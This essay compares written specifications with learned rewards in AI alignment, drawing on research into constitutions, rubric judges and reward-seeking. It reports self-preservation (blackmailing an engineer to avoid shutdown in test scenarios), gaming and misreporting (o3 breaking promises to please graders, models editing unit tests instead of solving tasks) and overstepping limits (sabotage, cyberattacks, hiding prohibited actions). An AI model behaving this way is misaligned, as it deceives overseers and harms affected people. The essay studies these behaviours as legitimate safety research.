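The most developed case against relying on written criteria comes from the study of contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a model's reward with the contract between an employer and a worker. In economics, a complete contract specifies the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would perfectly align the worker's incentives with the employer's aims, but in practice nobody can write one.

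Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The buyer and seller probably didn't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. People leave such gaps because they can't think of everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel to each of these causes in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of request and answer.

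The velatrine rubric has gaps of this kind. It does not cover a trial that ended early because the sponsor ran out of money, or one in which a third of the patients were lost to follow-up. A summary could omit either fact without losing points.

An incomplete list can also do damage through the items it contains. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they have a reason to spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to test, so the school may do better with a fixed salary. By the same reasoning, a developer who cannot measure whether a summary is clear might do well to reward it less for including confidence intervals, or even to drop an easily checked criterion. The padded answers from models trained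 on rubrics fit this prediction.

None of this gives preference-learned rewards an advantage. Labelers compare only the summaries they see, so their votes are incomplete too, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield direct their argument at specified rewards of every kind. The gaps differ mainly in how easy they are to find. If a rubric has no row for early stopping, anyone who looks for that row can see that it is missing. A reward model scores every summary, including kinds that no labeler judged, and readers can't tell from the score which kinds those are.

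Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and has learned a clear path. When a vase later appears on the path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person with the same contract would walk around the vase, because courts, customs and the fear of a bad reputation add unwritten terms to the contract.

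A rule to protect vases would not be enough. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, breaking the vase may be right, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think it is impossible to write all of a community's norms into a machine. They want systems that can consult those norms as a new employee would. Much of what trainee abstractors learned from supervisors rather than from the manual probably consisted of such norms.

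### What a rule's words cover

People can also agree on a rule but disagree about how to apply it. Suppose a third summary of the migraine trial says that velatrine "was generally well tolerated". One judge may decide that this reports the harms, since it tells readers how well patients tolerated the drug. Another may object that dizziness led four times as many patients to stop taking velatrine as to stop taking the placebo.

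Rules that name a specific item are easier to apply but cover less. For example, a narrower rule that required the percentage of patients in each group who stopped treatment because of side effects would settle the dispute, but a summary could satisfy it and still leave out a death.

In the check of GPT-4o's marks, disagreements were concentrated in qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity, and were less common for factual criteria and explicit constraints. A criterion such as "the summary is complete" therefore gives an auditor little more to check than a preference vote would.

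A judge model may also apply a clear rule for reasons nobody can inspect. Xie and colleagues compared asking a small model to write a verdict with training a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal activity. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, the written verdicts scored 0.443 for agreement with GPT-4o on scientific questions, and the classifier scored 0.835, where 1 is perfect.

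The classifier also worked better as a source of reward, raising the rubric score of a model in training from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with a larger judge that wrote its verdicts produced a score of 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. Developers therefore have good practical reasons to choose a judge that outputs only a probability for each criterion. But an auditor would then see, for example, an 80% probability that a summary reports the harms, with no explanation.

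An auditor can check many criteria directly, because anyone can see whether Summary A mentions dizziness. Checking a random sample of the judge's marks by hand would estimate the judge's error rate for each criterion. This is much harder for "completeness", because two careful people may disagree about whether a summary is complete, and the judge's unexplained reading of the word becomes the rule in practice.

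### Amendment and precedent

Some contracts are incomplete on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe cases where the parties expect to renegotiate when they know more, and cases where they expect a third party, such as a court, to fill the gaps. Both cases have equivalents for a written specification.

People can renegotiate a written standard by amending it. If an auditor finds a summary that hides the early end of a trial, the rubric's author can add a row for it, and everyone can see what changed. To correct the same fault in a reward model learned from preferences, the developer would have to collect new comparisons in which labelers notice the omission, retrain the reward model and test whether the fault is gone. An amendment is quicker to write, but it still comes after the first readers have been misled. It also doesn't change a model that has already learned from the old version,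 so the developer still has to retrain that model or put the new rule in its instructions.

Norms can develop through precedent, as they do in courts. A panel could rule that "generally well tolerated" does not count as reporting harms when patients on the drug stopped treatment more often than patients on the placebo, and publish its reasons. Later judges, human or machine, could follow the ruling in similar cases without anyone having to define "harms" exhaustively. Cochrane's guide for abstract writers, which shows original and revised versions side by side, already works a little like this. But as rulings accumulate, some may conflict. Somebody also has to decide which earlier case a new one most resembles, which takes the same sort of judgement that the rulings were supposed to reduce.

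Neither remedy works unless someone applies the result. The trial checklist improved abstracts most clearly at the journals that enforced it. An archive of precedents that judges don't consult would probably do no better than an unenforced guideline.

### From Constitutional AI to published specifications

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model criticize and revise its own answers according to short written principles, then trained it on the revisions. Next, a model chose the better answer in each of many pairs according to a principle, and the researchers trained a preference model on those choices to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

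That method started with written principles and ended with a single learned score for each answer. Anyone could read the principles, but an auditor couldn't tell from the score which of them an answer had satisfied.

Current specifications are much longer. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an order of authority that ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of developers and users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models. It is about 20,000 words long, according to the introduction to an episode of the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). The episode compares the document with constitutional law, including the question of fidelity to the text.

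Anthropic's earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the new one puts more weight on judgement in particular situations (Axios, 2026, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*). This addresses the vase problem, since a model with good judgement can handle cases that no rule mentions. It also makes audits harder, since good judgement is no easier to check than the completeness of a set of rules.

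Anthropic uses its constitution to train Claude as well as to describe it to the public. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company acknowledged that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. Because the text is published, outsiders can identify those failures, including ones the company would not have chosen to measure.

### Searching specifications for conflicts and gaps

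If specifications are incomplete contracts, testing should reveal their gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for these gaps by generating requests that forced a model to choose between two legitimate values, such as a user's freedom to decide and the avoidance of harm. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and measured how far the answers favoured one value or the other. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

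The researchers used these disagreements to find faults in the specifications. Some principles contradicted each other, and some wording allowed more than one reading. A disagreement between companies' models is only an indirect sign of a fault, because the companies train them differently and may want different behaviour. Disagreement is better evidence when the models are supposed to follow the same specification, though differences in training could still explain some of it.

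The results support the critics' prediction that a long, carefully written document will still contain conflicts. They also identify text that can be amended. A researcher who finds that two reward models score the same answer differently can't trace the disagreement to a particular sentence.

### Rules with reasons attached

Getting a model to follow a specification in situations it has never met is a separate problem from finding gaps in the text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of several ways to do this. The tests used fictional scenarios in which a model, acting as an agent, has a strong goal and could achieve it unethically by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotaging a competitor's research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

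The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining opportunities to misbehave. An LLM judge had checked only that the assistant did not misbehave in each example. The researchers then tried examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they used conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

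| Training material | Amount, in tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| none added | – | 22% |
| examples of declining | 30 million | 15% |
| examples of declining, with reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| more examples of declining, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| the same advice without its final rewrite | – | 19% |

The examples in the second row all passed the check, but the model learned rather little from them. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used in training, and the results were even worse. They suspect that its scores were a poor measure of proper behaviour in these scenarios, since it would have been extrapolating from comparisons of other kinds of conversation.

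The last two rows are the most relevant to written norms. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match that section. Without this step, nearly all of the benefit disappeared, even though the earlier drafts had also followed a general instruction to respect the constitution. A specific passage seems to have been more useful than a general reminder. But skipping the step removed both the passage and the second draft, so some of the gain may have come from revising alone.

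Training on the advice also improved behaviour in other situations more than training on examples that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, while training on the examples reduced unethical actions in the test without a matching improvement elsewhere. The test alone would not have shown this difference.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related runs, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure what made the stories work, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have done as well. If so, the details of the constitution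 mattered less than its general tone. Training on a different but equally well-written constitution would help to separate the effects of detail and tone.

These results favour explicit norms because a text, unlike a vote or a mark, can include the reason for a rule, and a model that has learned the reason may apply it to cases the rule doesn't cover. This advantage has little to do with auditing. Reporting checklist developers had already taken this approach by publishing an explanation for each item.

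Later experience at the same company was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, or tried to cover up prohibited actions. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalize better than others in a limited set of tests on older models, while Lindsey describes how newer models behaved across a much wider range of work.

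### Whether a written criterion stops a model from pleasing its grader

A model that learns from rewards may come to seek the grader's approval instead of the behaviour the grader is supposed to reward. As long as the two coincide, nobody can tell from its outputs which one it is seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where they differ. A user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered "4".

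To measure this tendency, the researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, changed what models believed about their graders. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards behaviour f and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences are the other way round. The measure is the difference in how often the copies do f:

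gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other authority wants f

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other authority. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show a model obeying, so the copies have no example to imitate.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a test of honesty on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in one training run. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by using it. The test measured how often each version broke its promise.

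| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who saw only the results from that condition would have judged it more honest than the early version. On a second task, about falsifying reports to regulators, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

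Writing the criterion down does not solve this problem. The models that Højmark and colleagues tested included two that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on programming tasks with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. A unit test is about as explicit as a criterion gets, yet both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On one measure of programming style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one of them, compared with 33 for the same model without this training. For the other it was 15 points, compared with 2. An exact criterion may even be easier to target, because a model that has inferred the list can neglect whatever is not on it.

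The same could happen with summaries. A model rewarded for reporting harms in drug trials might report them because patients need to know or because it expects a grader to look for them, and it would get the same marks either way. In the second case, it might leave out harms when summarising a surgical trial, or whenever it believed that nobody was checking. A developer could test for this with the same method, giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards full reporting of harms or a favourable account of the drug.

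Explicit norms help people see when the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. If the specification requires agents to keep their promises but the grader checks only whether the code runs, anyone who reads both can predict the conflict before training begins. The developer can then add honesty to the grader's criteria. That should improve behaviour wherever the model expects to be graded, but it would also make a model that only seeks approval harder to recognize.

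Højmark and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. The versions of o3 they tested came from a single training run aimed at capabilities and had no safety training, so released models may behave differently. Most of the tasks were short programming problems. The researchers also did not include OpenAI's Model Spec among the authorities, so the study doesn't show whether a published specification can influence a model as much as a grader does. They acknowledge that a model might give the Model Spec more weight than the grader.

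Kutasov and colleagues also used invented documents to teach models what Anthropic's constitution contains. A model could act on that knowledge because it has adopted the values or because it now has a better idea of what Anthropic's graders reward, and their experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. They do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. To prevent that, they write, developers still need a way to keep the rewards consistent with the constitution.
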